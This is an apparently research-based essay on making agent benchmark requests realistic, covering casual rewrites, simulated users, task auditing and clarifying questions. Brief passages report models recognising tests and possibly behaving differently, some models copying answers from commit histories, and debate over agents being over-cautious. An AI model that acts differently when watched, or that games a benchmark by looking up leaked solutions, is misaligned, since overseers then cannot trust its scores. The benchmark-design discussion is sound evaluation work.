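Real requests can also be formal. According to *AgentLogs* (2026), a collection of session logs from GitHub's cloud agents, developers can start such an agent by assigning it an issue. The agent then receives the issue itself as the user's request, so a casual rewrite would be less realistic than the original.

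### How often users name files and tools

Experts often write requests that are both casual and precise. In the survey for *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025), one developer reports giving as much information as possible, including file names, function names and error messages. Others usually give only the task.

Baumann and colleagues sorted whole sessions by the user's behaviour. The most common type was the "expert nitpicker", who has a stable goal and gives precise technical instructions or corrections. This type made up 36.7% of sessions even when the agent wrote virtually all the code. The exact share is uncertain because GPT-5.4 assigned the types and matched the human labels in only 69 of 100 test cases. It was also instructed to prefer this type to "other" when a user made specific technical demands.

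A rule like MCP-Bench's ban on every tool and platform name can therefore make some requests less realistic. Someone who has connected an agent to Notion presumably knows it is there and may well write "check Notion". Neither *SWE-chat* nor *RealSWE* counts how often users name a tool, so designers have no known rate to match. Coding logs would also be a weak guide to requests like those in MCP-Bench, since only 1.4% of the tool calls in SWE-chat went to MCP servers that users had installed. Leaving names out still makes sense in a test of tool choice, though it isn't necessary for realism.

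Tool names can also reach the agent without appearing in the request. Many repositories contain a file of standing instructions for coding agents, often called AGENTS.md. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026) found that agents use a tool more when this file mentions it, and that they rarely use some tools, such as the test runner pytest, unless the file mentions them. The agent's own software adds far more text. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, a test prompt of 21 characters made up less than 0.1% of what each agent sent to its model.

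A short request therefore doesn't mean that the agent knows little. A benchmark that shortens the request and also leaves out the standing instructions removes context that a real user may be relying on. In FrontierCode, a coding benchmark from the company Cognition, the agent receives a short task description along with the project's general rules on testing and style. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* describes the task descriptions as "humanlike" and a third as long as those in SWE-Bench Pro.

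### What users add later

Users probably add much of the precision in later messages, which would explain why SWE-chat found both sparse first requests and a high share of nitpickers. Baumann and colleagues found that users of Claude Code pushed back after about 46% of prompts, by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting that something was broken. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns.

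When users leave details out of their first message, they often correct the agent later. A benchmark that copies only the first message leaves out that correction, so an agent that misunderstands a short request fails the task, when in real use it might have lost only a few minutes. Even if the wording is realistic, the score then measures something stricter than whether the user would eventually have got what they wanted.

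Rewriting also leaves the choice of tasks unchanged. In SWE-chat, users ask for new code or debugging in about 24% of prompts and ask the agent to explain existing code or behaviour in 18%, while 13% of prompts concern version control. A benchmark made of bug reports and feature requests will not have this mix, even if each message sounds natural.

### Why a model told to sound human has a style of its own

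A rewriting prompt like MCP-Bench's lists habits for the model to imitate, such as hedging or mentioning a boss. A person does one or two of these in some messages, whereas a model that follows the list tends to do most of them in every message. Developers also train models to be polite and thorough, which probably adds to this.

The best measurements come from simulated users, language models that play the customer in a test. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, gave the 165 τ-Bench tasks to 451 people and 31 models, who all played the same customers and dealt with the same agent. To compare a model's rate m for some habit with the human rate h, they use

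similarity = 100 × 2 × min(m, h) / (m + h)

The score is 100 if the rates are equal and approaches 0 as the difference between them grows. The table shows the formula applied to three habits of GPT-4o.

| Share of turns that are | People | GPT-4o | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 29.0% | 1.0% | 7 |
| Polite | 15.3% | 49.0% | 48 |
| Uncertain | 7.3% | 14.6% | 67 |

The formula compares only overall rates, so a model that was polite in 15.3% of its turns would score 100 even if it was polite in different situations than users are.

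Other comparisons found the same difference in politeness but not in length. In *Lost in Simulation*, 39.2% of simulated users' turns contained polite phrases, compared with 19.9% of people's turns, but both wrote about the same number of words per turn. *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation* (2026) compared models' messages with real users' messages and found that the models were more polite and hedged more, while real users were more direct and emotional, especially when a service had failed them. The evidence from real users is useful because the people in Zhou and colleagues' experiment were acting out instructions and had no real flight to change.

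More instructions don't necessarily make simulated users more realistic. Zhou and colleagues used their findings to write a prompt telling GPT-5 mini to behave more like a person. On 50 tasks, some of its habits moved closer to human rates, but its overall likeness score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. *Lost in Simulation* tested a narrower instruction to limit politeness, which reduced some of the gaps between simulated and human users.

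These results suggest caution about the hedging that MCP-Bench's rewriting prompt requires. In Kim and colleagues' analysis, most real coding requests sounded confident and were not in the first person, and hedging did not consistently distinguish them from formal issues. People may hedge more when asking for help with a camping trip or a medical question, but a designer would need logs of such requests to know.

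### A test for rewritten requests

Comparing a set of rewrites with a set of logged requests mixes up style and subject, because a message about camping differs from a bug report whoever writes it. A designer can avoid this by starting from real requests:

1. Set aside a few hundred real requests that nobody used when writing the rewriting prompt.
2. Have someone expand each one into a detailed specification, like those in the benchmark.
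3. Let the rewriting model turn each specification into a casual request, without showing it the real one.
4. Compare the two versions of each request on length, missing details, named files and tools, number of goals, hedging and politeness.
5. Show readers both versions, in random order, and ask which one a person wrote.

With 200 pairs and one guess for each, readers who can't tell rewritten requests from real ones will usually be right between 43% and 57% of the time. If readers are right 80% of the time, the designer can use the reasons they give to decide what to change. The count of missing details matters most for fairness, because it shows whether the rewriting model leaves out only what real users leave out.

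Kim and colleagues instead had human annotators and a judge model assess whether the rewrites had the intended style and kept the original meaning. A rewrite can pass both checks and still not read like something a user would type.

### Rewriting modelled on logs

*Saving SWE-Bench* (2026), by Garg, Steenhoek and Huang, turns GitHub issues into user-style messages based on patterns in developers' real interactions with agents. Kim and colleagues call it the closest work to their own but point out that its rewrites change a task's information and tone at the same time.

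RealSWE separates the information in a task from its writing style. GPT-5.4 first assigns each sentence to a category, such as the problem, the desired behaviour or the steps to reproduce it, without changing the words. It then rewrites the sentences in the style of the logs but keeps code, error messages and file paths exactly as they were. Researchers can include any combination of categories, so the same bug can appear with or without a statement of the desired behaviour. The task must contain every category for this to work, which is one reason only 381 of the 1,229 tasks remain.

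In the standard version of the benchmark, 73% of tasks give the agent only the problem, and the other 27% add miscellaneous information. One request is "Add a `skip-checks` option to the `runserver` command." It is short but names both the option and the command, as a developer probably would.

The rewrites still differ from the logs of real requests in a few ways. Every rewrite is casual, imperative, confident and not in the first person, which was the most common style on each of four measures. But only 51% of real requests are imperative, so at least 49% don't have this combination. About 12% of real requests also contain more information than any request in the standard version. Some traces of GitHub remain too. One request about a plotting library ends with "attn @ericpre", which alerts another person on GitHub but would be odd in a message to an agent.

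All seven models solved fewer tasks with the realistic requests than with the original texts. Their success rates fell by 4.0 to 8.0 percentage points, or 6.4 on average. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the best of them, fell from 53.9% to 45.9%, while MiMo V2.5 Pro rose from fourth place to second. Kim and colleagues did not test the strongest models of the time, such as GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, which may be better at working out what information is missing from a request.

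For four of the models, they also removed information from the bug reports in steps.

| Change to the bug report | Average effect on tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Casual style, with all information kept | 0.0 points |
| Miscellaneous information, environment and steps to reproduce removed | −1.8 points |
| Desired behaviour removed as well | −8.0 points |

For feature requests, changing the style lowered scores by an average of 1.8 points, which could be chance, and removing the motivation lowered them by 3.4. In these experiments, tone hardly mattered, and most of the loss on bug fixes came from removing the desired behaviour. Only 5% of real bug reports in the logs include the desired behaviour, so removing it matches what users usually write.

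Some of those eight points may still come from agents having to guess what the hidden tests require. Each SWE-Bench Pro task comes with a list of requirements that its hidden tests check, and Kim and colleagues merged this list into the task text before sorting the sentences. Removing the desired behaviour therefore probably removes some of those requirements. But the agent still receives the list of function names and inputs where a task has one, so it should rarely fail because it couldn't guess a name like `get_annotation`.

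The experiment also helps show whether scores fall because models have memorised the original issues. The issues and their fixes are public, so a model may have seen both in training and may recall the fix when it reads the familiar text. Rewriting the issue would then lower the model's score even if the request were just as clear. But when Kim and colleagues changed the style and kept the information, the four models fixed as many bugs on average as before. Memorised phrasing therefore explains little of the fall in this experiment.

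A model could still recognise an issue from an error message or code, because the rewrites keep these word for word. Removing the steps to reproduce the bug, which often include code, made no consistent difference, so this kind of recognition probably didn't matter much either. Tasks from private repositories, or tasks newer than the models, would be a stronger test. *Saving SWE-Bench* needs the same check. Its rewrites change tone and content together, so if scores fall, we can't tell whether the models no longer recognise the issues or are missing information they need.

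### Conversations modelled on logs

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Tool-Use in the Wild*, used logs to design whole conversations. Their benchmark, WildToolBench, has 256 scenarios with four tasks each, or 1,024 tasks. From a large collection of user logs they took ideas for scenarios and three habits that make requests difficult:

- Users put several simple goals into one message, such as finding popular films and making a survey slide about them.
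- They leave out information that came up earlier in the conversation.
- They switch between giving tasks, asking follow-up questions and chatting.

Language models wrote the conversations, using samples from the logs as examples. They wrote several versions of each user message, and human experts chose the best one and edited it. Five experts also inspected every tool call in the reference solutions. Pairs of experts then repeatedly checked random samples of 20% of the data and discussed the errors. The reported quality rate rose from 62% to 78%, 86%, 94% and finally 100%. The whole process took nine experts a month.

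The main fault the experts found was that the conversations were too tidy. In one, the user asks about the weather in Beijing and then writes "What is the weather like in Shanghai today?" The experts changed the second question to "How about Shanghai?" The models wrote this way even though they were given examples from real logs, which is a good reason to have people read the output.

The best of the 57 models, Gemini 2.0 Thinking, completed 14.5% of the scenarios. A scenario counts only if the model gets all four tasks right, which makes the result look worse than it is. The same model solved 61% of the individual tasks, and 0.61⁴ is about 14%. GPT-5 solved 49% of the tasks and 5.9% of the scenarios. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do much better.

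Yu and colleagues conclude that the difficulty comes more from how users behave than from how complicated the tasks are. Some of their results fit this. For example, Gemini 2.0 Thinking solved 78% of the first tasks in a conversation but only 50% of the fourth, which depend more on what came before. However, longer conversations can cause errors in other ways, and the benchmark has no tidy version of the same conversations for comparison. The experts' edits could provide one if the team kept the unedited messages.

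WildToolBench also doesn't reproduce how often users make each type of request. A quarter of its tasks need one tool, a quarter need several tools, a quarter need a clarifying question, and a quarter are chat that needs no tool. This balance is useful for comparing skills, but Yu and colleagues do not report how common each type is in the logs. A model's average score could therefore be quite different on a real mix of requests.

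### Using the real request

A benchmark designer with access to logs can use real requests unchanged. CursorBench, from the company behind the Cursor code editor, takes its tasks from real sessions, according to Epoch AI. Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* describes one task consisting of an error trace and the word "fix". Another tests whether the model questions a user who blames the wrong part of the program. A rewriting model told to add context and feelings would be unlikely to produce either request.

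Using real requests has drawbacks too. Kim and colleagues note that CursorBench is closed, so outsiders can't inspect its tasks. They also point out that in benchmarks of this kind, the wording varies along with the task, the repository and the difficulty, which makes the effect of wording hard to isolate. To measure that effect, a designer still needs to write a second version of each request. Adding detail to a real request may be safer than imitating a user from a specification, because at least one of the two versions is then certain to be realistic.

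### Whether the model takes the request for a test

A request can also be realistic in that the model doesn't recognise it as a test. This matters because a model that recognises a test may behave differently than it would with a real user. Casual wording might make this recognition less likely, but the evidence is thin. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) cites an experiment by Devbunova (2026) with probes, simple detectors that read a model's internal activity. Probes trained to tell benchmark questions from ordinary chat responded mainly to the prompt's format. When the experiment varied format and context independently, a probe could still detect whether the context was a test.

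A casual rewrite might therefore lower a simple probe's reading only because the format changed, while the model still recognises the test from other clues, such as made-up data. To claim that casual wording makes a model less likely to recognise a test, a designer would have to run both wordings and check whether the model behaves differently, for instance by saying less often that it may be being tested.

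## Checking that the rewritten task can still be solved

A request can read exactly like a user's message and still leave out something the grader requires. Before using a rewrite, designers therefore have to check whether a capable agent could complete the task and get credit for it. They can have people review the rewrite, have a language model rate it, or run agents on it.

| Check | Evidence it uses | Faults it tends to miss |
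|---|---|---|
| Human review | The request, the tests and often a known solution | Details that look obvious to someone who knows the solution |
| Language model's rating | Usually the same texts | Gaps that the rating instructions don't point to, and anything outside the texts |
| Trial runs | Whether agents pass | Gaps that agents fill from memory or by luck |

Most of the evidence comes from SWE-bench and its successors, whose requests are based on developers' GitHub issues. Like casual rewrites, these requests can leave out details needed to pass the hidden tests, which come from one particular solution.

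### A review by 93 developers

OpenAI had 93 developers with Python experience screen 1,699 SWE-bench tasks (*Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, 2024). Each developer first had to pass a test based on 50 tasks that OpenAI's engineers had labelled. Three developers then separately rated each task from 0 to 3 on whether the issue was underspecified and whether the tests would reject valid solutions. OpenAI discarded any task that at least one developer rated 2 or 3 on either question, along with tasks that had other serious faults.

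The developers found 38.3% of the issues underspecified and 61.1% of the tests potentially unfair. In all, the screening removed 68.3% of the tasks, and 500 of the rest became SWE-bench Verified.

In one unfair task, the user reports that scikit-learn, a machine learning library, ignores a setting called `copy`, and asks whether they have missed something. To pass, the agent has to make the library show a deprecation warning that matches wording the developers settled on in a discussion the agent can't see.

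GPT-4o solved 16% of the tasks in the original benchmark and 33.2% of those in the screened one. Scores also rose among tasks of similar estimated difficulty, which suggests the screening removed impossible tasks, not just hard ones.

Keeping the most severe rating catches more faults but also discards more good tasks. If three reviewers judge independently and each objects to 70% of bad tasks and 15% of good ones, at least one of them objects to 97% of the bad tasks (1 − 0.3³) and 39% of the good ones (1 − 0.85³). OpenAI accepted this loss to be more confident in the remaining tasks. A designer with only a hundred rewrites might prefer to repair the ones that reviewers object to. Review is also expensive, at about $100 and an hour of work per task, according to *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* (2026).

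### What the developers missed

Many faults survived the screening. The later audit found flaws in 82 of 138 hard tasks (59.4%), or 16% of the whole benchmark, and three developers had approved each of those 82 tasks. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) divides the faults into two main kinds. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests require specific details of the solution, such as the function name `get_annotation`. In another 18.8%, they check behaviour that the issue doesn't mention. For example, the developers of SymPy, a mathematics library, fixed three bugs in one change. The task describes only one, but the tests cover all three, so agents often fix that bug and still fail.

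Three reviewers who know the same solution may well find the same details obvious and all miss the same fault, which should rarely happen with independent reviewers. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) similarly suggests that benchmark authors make mistakes because they get used to their own solution and forget that others don't know it.

Tu and colleagues had language models compare the instructions, reference solution, grading script and environment of each task in ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data analysis tasks that its creators and nine subject experts had reviewed in several rounds. They found 12 faults, all of which the benchmark's creators confirmed. In one task, the instructions name one data file and the reference solution reads another. In another, the agent must list drugs in SMILES, a text notation for molecules, but the grading script checks for names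 such as Foscarnet. Someone who reads only the instructions would notice neither fault. Rewriting a task adds another text that must be consistent with the task's other parts.

### How reliable a language model's rating is

Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, asked two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, to compare issues with their hidden tests. Each model had to decide whether a competent developer who had read the issue but not the tests could write a correct fix that would fail them. If so, the model also had to describe a reasonable fix that would fail. A task counted as faulty only if both models answered yes.

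In one faulty task, a date field in the web framework Django crashes when someone enters a very large year. The issue doesn't specify what the field should return instead of crashing, but the test passes only if it returns the text "0-0-0". A fix that returned what the user had typed would stop the crash but fail the test.

The two models flagged 89% of 112 tasks that human audits had found too strict. They wrongly flagged 4% of 94 tasks that reviewers had cleared and nearly all leading agents solved. On SWE-bench Verified, they flagged 23% of tasks. Agents' results fit these verdicts, since on average 31% of the top 30 leaderboard submissions solved a flagged task, while 88% solved an unflagged one.

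Aggarwal and Hu then had Claude Opus 5.5 loosen the tests of the flagged tasks, and 61% of 2,186 previously rejected fixes passed. When it also loosened tests that neither model had flagged, 29% of the rejected fixes passed. So some of the 61% are probably wrong fixes that passed only because the tests were weaker.

Ratings can also be much less reliable. *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* compared several raters on 300 Python tasks where all human reviewers had agreed on whether the issue was clear. Only 18 of these issues were underspecified. The counts in the table are calculated from the published error rates.

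| Rater | Underspecified issues found (of 18) | Clear issues wrongly flagged (of 282) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, asked directly | 6 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, asked directly | 9 | 46 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, asked directly | 10 | 16 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, exploring the code as an agent in Codex | 10 | 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, with lessons drawn from earlier human reviews | 11 | 7 |

When asked directly, GPT-5.6 Luna flagged 26 issues as underspecified but was right about only 10, largely because so few of the issues it checked were underspecified. Rewriting removes information on purpose, so a benchmark designer would probably have a higher share of underspecified tasks. If 120 of 300 rewrites were underspecified and the error rates stayed the same, the model would flag about 77 rewrites, be right about 67 of them, and miss the other 53 underspecified ones.

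Stronger models may partly explain Aggarwal and Hu's better results, but the instructions also matter. When GPT-5.6 Luna was asked directly about a related question, whether a task's tests were adequate, it found 4 of 56 bad cases. With SPICE, an earlier rating tool that also supplies code from the repository, it found 50 but also rejected 26 of 109 good cases.

To check a rewrite, the designer could give a model the rewritten request and the grading rules, and ask it to describe a correct result that the grader would reject. A person can check such an example much more easily than a score. The model should not see the original task. MCP-Bench's filter did show it, which was a weakness. But the model needs access to the agent's files and tools to tell whether the agent could look up a missing detail.

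OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* compares model-assisted and human review of tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor with 731 public tasks. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. Agents that could read and run the code examined these, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. The comparison doesn't show who was right where they disagreed, and neither group examined the 445 tasks that passed the filter.

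### What a trial run can prove

An agent's success on the rewritten task doesn't prove that the request contains enough information, because the agent may have got the missing part from somewhere else. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't explicitly specify. The model's reasoning shows that it recalled this parameter from Django's release notes.

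Agents can also find an answer that the designer accidentally left accessible. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, dropped SWE-Bench Pro after finding that some models had copied solutions from the projects' commit histories (the records of past changes).

Lax tests also cause false successes. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found 26 tasks in SWE-bench Verified with insufficient tests. Of the 584 fixes that passed those tests, 92 were wrong.

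Passes on broken tasks are common in SWE-Bench Pro. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of its tasks are broken, yet the best pass rate has reached 80.3%. Even if that model solved every sound task, it must also have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some broken tasks have lax tests that are easy to pass, while others require the agent to guess or remember a detail.

Failures are also hard to interpret, because the task may be too hard in any wording. Kim and colleagues considered using tasks from another benchmark, DeepSWE, for RealSWE. Only 19 were suitable, and DeepSeek V4 Pro solved none of them even with the original text, so a rewrite could not have lowered its score. A designer should therefore run the original tasks first and leave out any that no agent can solve.

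The transcripts of trial runs are often more informative than the scores. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, had Claude audit eight benchmarks twice, once from the task materials alone and once with transcripts and test results as well. The share of tasks marked as having a major fault was 8.5 percentage points higher on average in the second audit. The first audit caught only about half of the tasks that the second marked this way. A transcript can show, for example, that an agent did what the request said and failed because a program was missing from its environment.

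### How LHAW removes information

*LHAW*, from Scale AI, combines a language model's ratings with trial runs. It studies missing information, so it removes details from a task without making the tone more casual. Its tasks come from MCP-Atlas, SWE-Bench Pro and TheAgentCompany, a benchmark of office work in a simulated software company.

First, Gemini 3 Flash splits the original task into segments, each with one piece of information, such as a file name or a time limit. It gives each segment two scores, which can be 0, 0.5 or 1:

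- Criticality is 1 if a wrong value would make the task fail, 0.5 if it would make the result worse, and 0 if the difference would be cosmetic.
- Guessability is 0 if someone has to tell the agent the value, 0.5 if the agent could find it by looking around, and 1 if it is obvious.

The two scores determine which segments matter most:

priority = criticality × (1 − guessability)

The name of an output file that the grader looks for gets 1 × (1 − 0) = 1. An input file that the agent could find by listing a folder gets 1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.5, even if the task would fail without it.

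Next, the model removes one or more segments using one of three strategies. *Delete* takes the information out, *vaguify* replaces it with something vague, and *genericize* replaces it with a generic phrase. The table shows all three for a spreadsheet-formatting task.

| Version | Colour of the header cells | Position of the values |
|---|---|---|
| Original | "skyblue (#87CEEB)" | "horizontally centered in their cells" |
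| Delete | Not given | "in their cells" |
| Vaguify | "a specific shade of blue" | "centered in their cells" |
| Genericize | "an appropriate color" | "suitably aligned in their cells" |

These versions are different requests. "A specific shade of blue" suggests that the user has one in mind, so a good agent would try to find out which. "An appropriate color" leaves the choice to the agent, and light green headers would satisfy the request as written. The deleted version requires the agent to make sure that the values are in their cells, where they already are before it starts.

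The model's ratings can also overstate what is missing. One payroll task loses the instruction to calculate each employee's total earnings, but the request still names the attendance data and salary rates and asks for a spreadsheet with the columns "Name" and "Total Earnings". Most people would know what to calculate, yet *LHAW* expects the agent to ask.

### Sorting the variants by trial runs

Agents then attempt each variant several times, usually three. *LHAW* records which of the grader's checkpoints each attempt passed and sorts the variants into four classes.

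| Class | Successful attempts | Results of the attempts | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome-critical | None | Any, unless the variant is a new task | The agent needs the missing information |
| Divergent | At least one | Different | The agent sometimes fills the gap correctly |
| Benign | All | Identical | The agent reliably infers what is missing |
| New task | None | Identical, and correct for the request as written | The request now asks for something else |

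Removing the age range from a request to find all users between 18 and 34 creates a new task, because "find all users" is a complete request. *LHAW* discards variants like this. On TheAgentCompany, 18 of 233 candidates were new tasks, 146 were outcome-critical, 54 were divergent and 15 were benign.

With only three attempts, a variant can be misclassified. An agent that completes a variant 20% of the time will fail all three attempts in 51% of cases (0.8³), so the variant will count as outcome-critical even though the agent can sometimes solve it. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time has the same 51% chance of succeeding three times, which can make a variant look benign even though the agent sometimes fails. Ten attempts would separate these cases much better but would cost more than three times as much.

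The trials also can't distinguish an inference from a lucky habit, such as always using the file name that the grader happens to expect.

### The 285 variants and the results

The published set has 285 variants, all made by deletion: 100 from MCP-Atlas, 100 from SWE-Bench Pro and 85 from TheAgentCompany. The table shows the share of tasks that an agent solved at least once in three attempts (pass@3).

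| Benchmark and agent | Original tasks | Variants | Variants, if the agent can ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas, Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 47% | 78% |
| MCP-Atlas, GPT-5.2 | 100% | 42% | 74% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96% | 79% | 79% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.2 | 88% | 69% | 91% |
| TheAgentCompany, Claude Opus 4.5 | 62% | 32% | 39% |

On MCP-Atlas, each variant comes from a different original task, so the columns are directly comparable. By asking questions, Claude Opus 4.5 recovered 31 of the 53 points it had lost. The SWE-Bench Pro variants come from only 75 original tasks, so some tasks count more than once. This may be one reason GPT-5.2 appears to do better on incomplete requests than on complete ones.

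The number of deleted segments also affects the solve rate. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 60.5% of the MCP-Atlas variants with one segment deleted and 38.7% of those with two deleted. When it could ask the simulated user questions, it solved about 74% and 81%, respectively. The simulated user had more information to give when two segments were deleted, and this apparently more than made up for the second missing segment.

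### What the agents asked

*LHAW* gives agents a tool for asking the user questions, with GPT-4.1 playing the user. GPT-4.1 is given the original task and told what was deleted. On MCP-Atlas, it must reply that it isn't sure or can't remember when the original task doesn't contain the answer.

The agents were also warned that the task might lack critical information and that an automatic grader would check for exact answers. Real users rarely give such warnings, so agents would probably ask less often in normal use. The warning may also have made the agents more careful in other ways, so the user's answers may not account for all the recovered points.

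GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both gained 32 points on MCP-Atlas by asking questions, but GPT-5.2 asked far more of them. It asked in more than nine out of ten runs, often several questions at once. *LHAW* divides the gain by the total number of questions in all runs, which gives 0.17 points per question for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.07 for GPT-5.2.

The description of the user given to an agent also affects its performance. The team tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 three times on each of the 100 MCP-Atlas variants, with different descriptions of the user. The last column shows the gain in the average share of checkpoints passed.

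| What the agent knows about the user | Questions in 300 runs | Gain from asking |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing in particular | 186 | 23.3 points |
| Sitting with the agent, ready to answer | 266 | 25.6 points |
| Working on other things, but available | 241 | 23.8 points |
| Very busy, interrupt only to avoid a factual failure | 124 | 16.7 points |

The agent asked more than twice as many questions with an attentive user as with a busy one, and gained about nine more points. It also asked 80 more questions with the attentive user than with the standard description, but gained only 2.3 more points. Most of the useful questions were apparently among the first the agent asked.

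Asking questions helps only if they are about the missing information. A language model reviewed the runs in which agents asked questions and found that, on average, they had asked too little about what was missing in 26% of these runs and in 48% of the ones that failed.

### Vague wording compared with deletion

A casual rewrite is more likely to replace a file name with "the file" than to delete it. The 285 variants don't cover such replacements, but *LHAW* includes a smaller comparison of the three strategies with Gemini 3 Flash on TheAgentCompany. The agent solved 29.6% of the variants with deleted information, 27.5% of those with generic phrases and 19.2% of those with vague wording. About 76% of the vague variants were outcome-critical, compared with 63% of the deleted ones.

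The team suggests that a phrase like "the file" leads agents to make a confident but wrong assumption, whereas they more easily notice a detail that is missing entirely. This is plausible, especially when an agent can ask for the missing detail. But the comparison covers only one model and one benchmark, and the team didn't test the explanation separately.

Something similar could happen with MCP-Bench's "around 150 or so". An agent can put an approximate number straight into a tool, whereas a missing number makes it clear that the agent has to look for one or choose one. Designers testing whether agents notice missing information should therefore try both versions, since the vague wording may be the harder test.

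### Why these losses don't measure casual wording

The variants behind the fall from 100% to 47% remove information that a language model had picked out as important, while keeping the original tone and sentence structure as far as possible. A casual rewrite might keep all of that information, so the fall doesn't measure the effect of talking to an agent casually.

The original tasks are not typical either. On MCP-Atlas, the team used only tasks that Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 had each solved at least once in three attempts. This makes sense because a missing detail can't hurt an agent that would have failed anyway, but it guarantees these models a baseline of 100%. They would probably miss a few of the original tasks if the team ran them again, since an agent that solves a task half the time has a 12.5% chance of failing all three new attempts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini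 3 Flash, which were not used to select the tasks, solved 87% and 93% of them.

The team also chose the mix of variants. It generated 666 from MCP-Atlas and kept 50 that were outcome-critical, 30 that were divergent and 20 that were benign. Half of the variants are therefore there because agents had failed them. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 14% of the first class, 73% of the second and 90% of the third, which gives the overall score:

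0.5 × 14% + 0.3 × 73% + 0.2 × 90% ≈ 47%

If the set had contained 20 outcome-critical, 30 divergent and 50 benign variants, the same agent with the same skill would have scored about 70%. Selection doesn't always make the loss larger. On TheAgentCompany, after the team removed the new tasks, 68% of the candidates were outcome-critical, but only 47% of the published variants are.

GPT-5.2's 69% score on SWE-Bench Pro seems to follow entirely from how the variants were selected. It solved none of the 31 outcome-critical variants and all of the 34 divergent and 35 benign ones, so its score is simply the share of divergent and benign variants in the chosen mix. This pattern is what we would see if GPT-5.2's own runs had defined the classes. Its entire gain from asking also comes from variants it had failed, and it might have solved some of those on a second try without asking.

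These choices suit *LHAW*, which is meant to give agents many situations where they should ask for clarification. To estimate what users lose by writing casually, a designer would need to rewrite a representative sample of ordinary tasks and not drop any because of how agents performed.

### Classes that change with the agents

Without asking any questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 45% of the SWE-Bench Pro variants on which GPT-5.2 had failed every time. Whether a variant is "outcome-critical" therefore depends on the agent. As agents get better at searching files and reading code, they will solve more of these variants, and some of the variants will become divergent or benign. The agents in these experiments date from late 2025, so some variants have probably changed class already.

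The label can also change if a later model saw the original tasks in training, which is possible because *LHAW* is public. That model could fill in a missing detail from memory, as GPT-5.2 did with `edit_only`, and the variant would look benign even though the request is no more complete than before.

Scores on some rewritten tasks should never improve, because agents can't recover the missing detail. A designer can note where an agent could find each deleted detail, if anywhere, and compare later results against the notes. If an agent starts picking the right shade of blue for a spreadsheet although no file mentions it, the designer should check whether the answer has leaked.

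## Deciding whether the agent may ask the user

An agent that can't find the right shade of blue in any file could ask the user. In many benchmarks nobody would answer, so the agent has to guess, and a run that ends with a sensible question counts as a failure. If the designer adds a user who replies, usually a simulated one, the score also measures when the agent asks and what it asks. Faults in the simulated user's replies can then distort the score, just as faults in the grader can.

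### When nobody answers

*Beyond Ideal Instruction* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces RUT-Bench, which compares several ways in which users make a task harder. Each of its 234 tasks has one version with a clear, cooperative user and six that each add one difficulty. The table gives average success rates for five proprietary models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6.

| What the user does | Success rate |
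|---|---|
| Gives a clear and complete request | 42.9% |
| Brings up unrelated goals | 39.3% |
| Is impatient or hostile | 38.1% |
| Adds irrelevant information | 35.9% |
| Sets contradictory conditions | 33.7% |
| Mentions options that don't exist | 31.8% |
| Leaves out essential details | 23.5% |

Missing details lowered scores by 19 points and impatience by only 5, which fits RealSWE's finding that content matters more than tone. But a language model wrote all the user's messages in advance, fewer than two per task on average. As in AM-Bench, an agent that asks for a missing date apparently gets no answer.

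Yang, Xu and colleagues nevertheless call agents over-cautious when they stop and rely on the user to clarify. This is fair if the date is somewhere in the environment, but their rewriting prompt also allows removing details that the agent can recover only by asking. The 19 points therefore cover both agents that failed to look and agents that were right to ask, and the published scores don't separate the two.

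### Three versions of the same issue

Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Ambig-SWE*, measured how much agents gain from asking. They ran the 500 GitHub issues in SWE-bench Verified under three conditions:

- Full: the agent gets the original issue and the developers' discussion of it, and can't ask questions.
- Hidden: the agent gets only a short summary of the issue, and can't ask questions.
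- Interaction: the agent gets the summary and can question GPT-4o, which plays the user and has the full issue.

GPT-4o also wrote the summaries, with instructions to make each one so abstract that a coding agent could not solve the issue from it. Half of the summaries kept 3% or less of the names and other specific terms in the original. One described a method that failed on byte input but left out the method's name. Claude Sonnet 4 asked for the name and learned that it was `Header.fromstring`. Real issues that reviewers had judged underspecified contained more code and error messages than these summaries, so the Hidden condition is probably harsher than most casual rewrites.

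The results are now mainly of historical interest. Claude Sonnet 3.5 solved 39.6% of the issues in the Interaction condition, which is about 80% of its score in the Full condition. Llama 3.1 70B reached 54% of its Full score and Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89%. The 89% is less certain because the paper reports Claude Sonnet 4's success rate as below 50% in one place and above 60% in another.

These shares can make asking look more effective than it was, because agents also solve some issues without asking. The share of the loss that asking recovers is

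(interaction − hidden) / (full − hidden)

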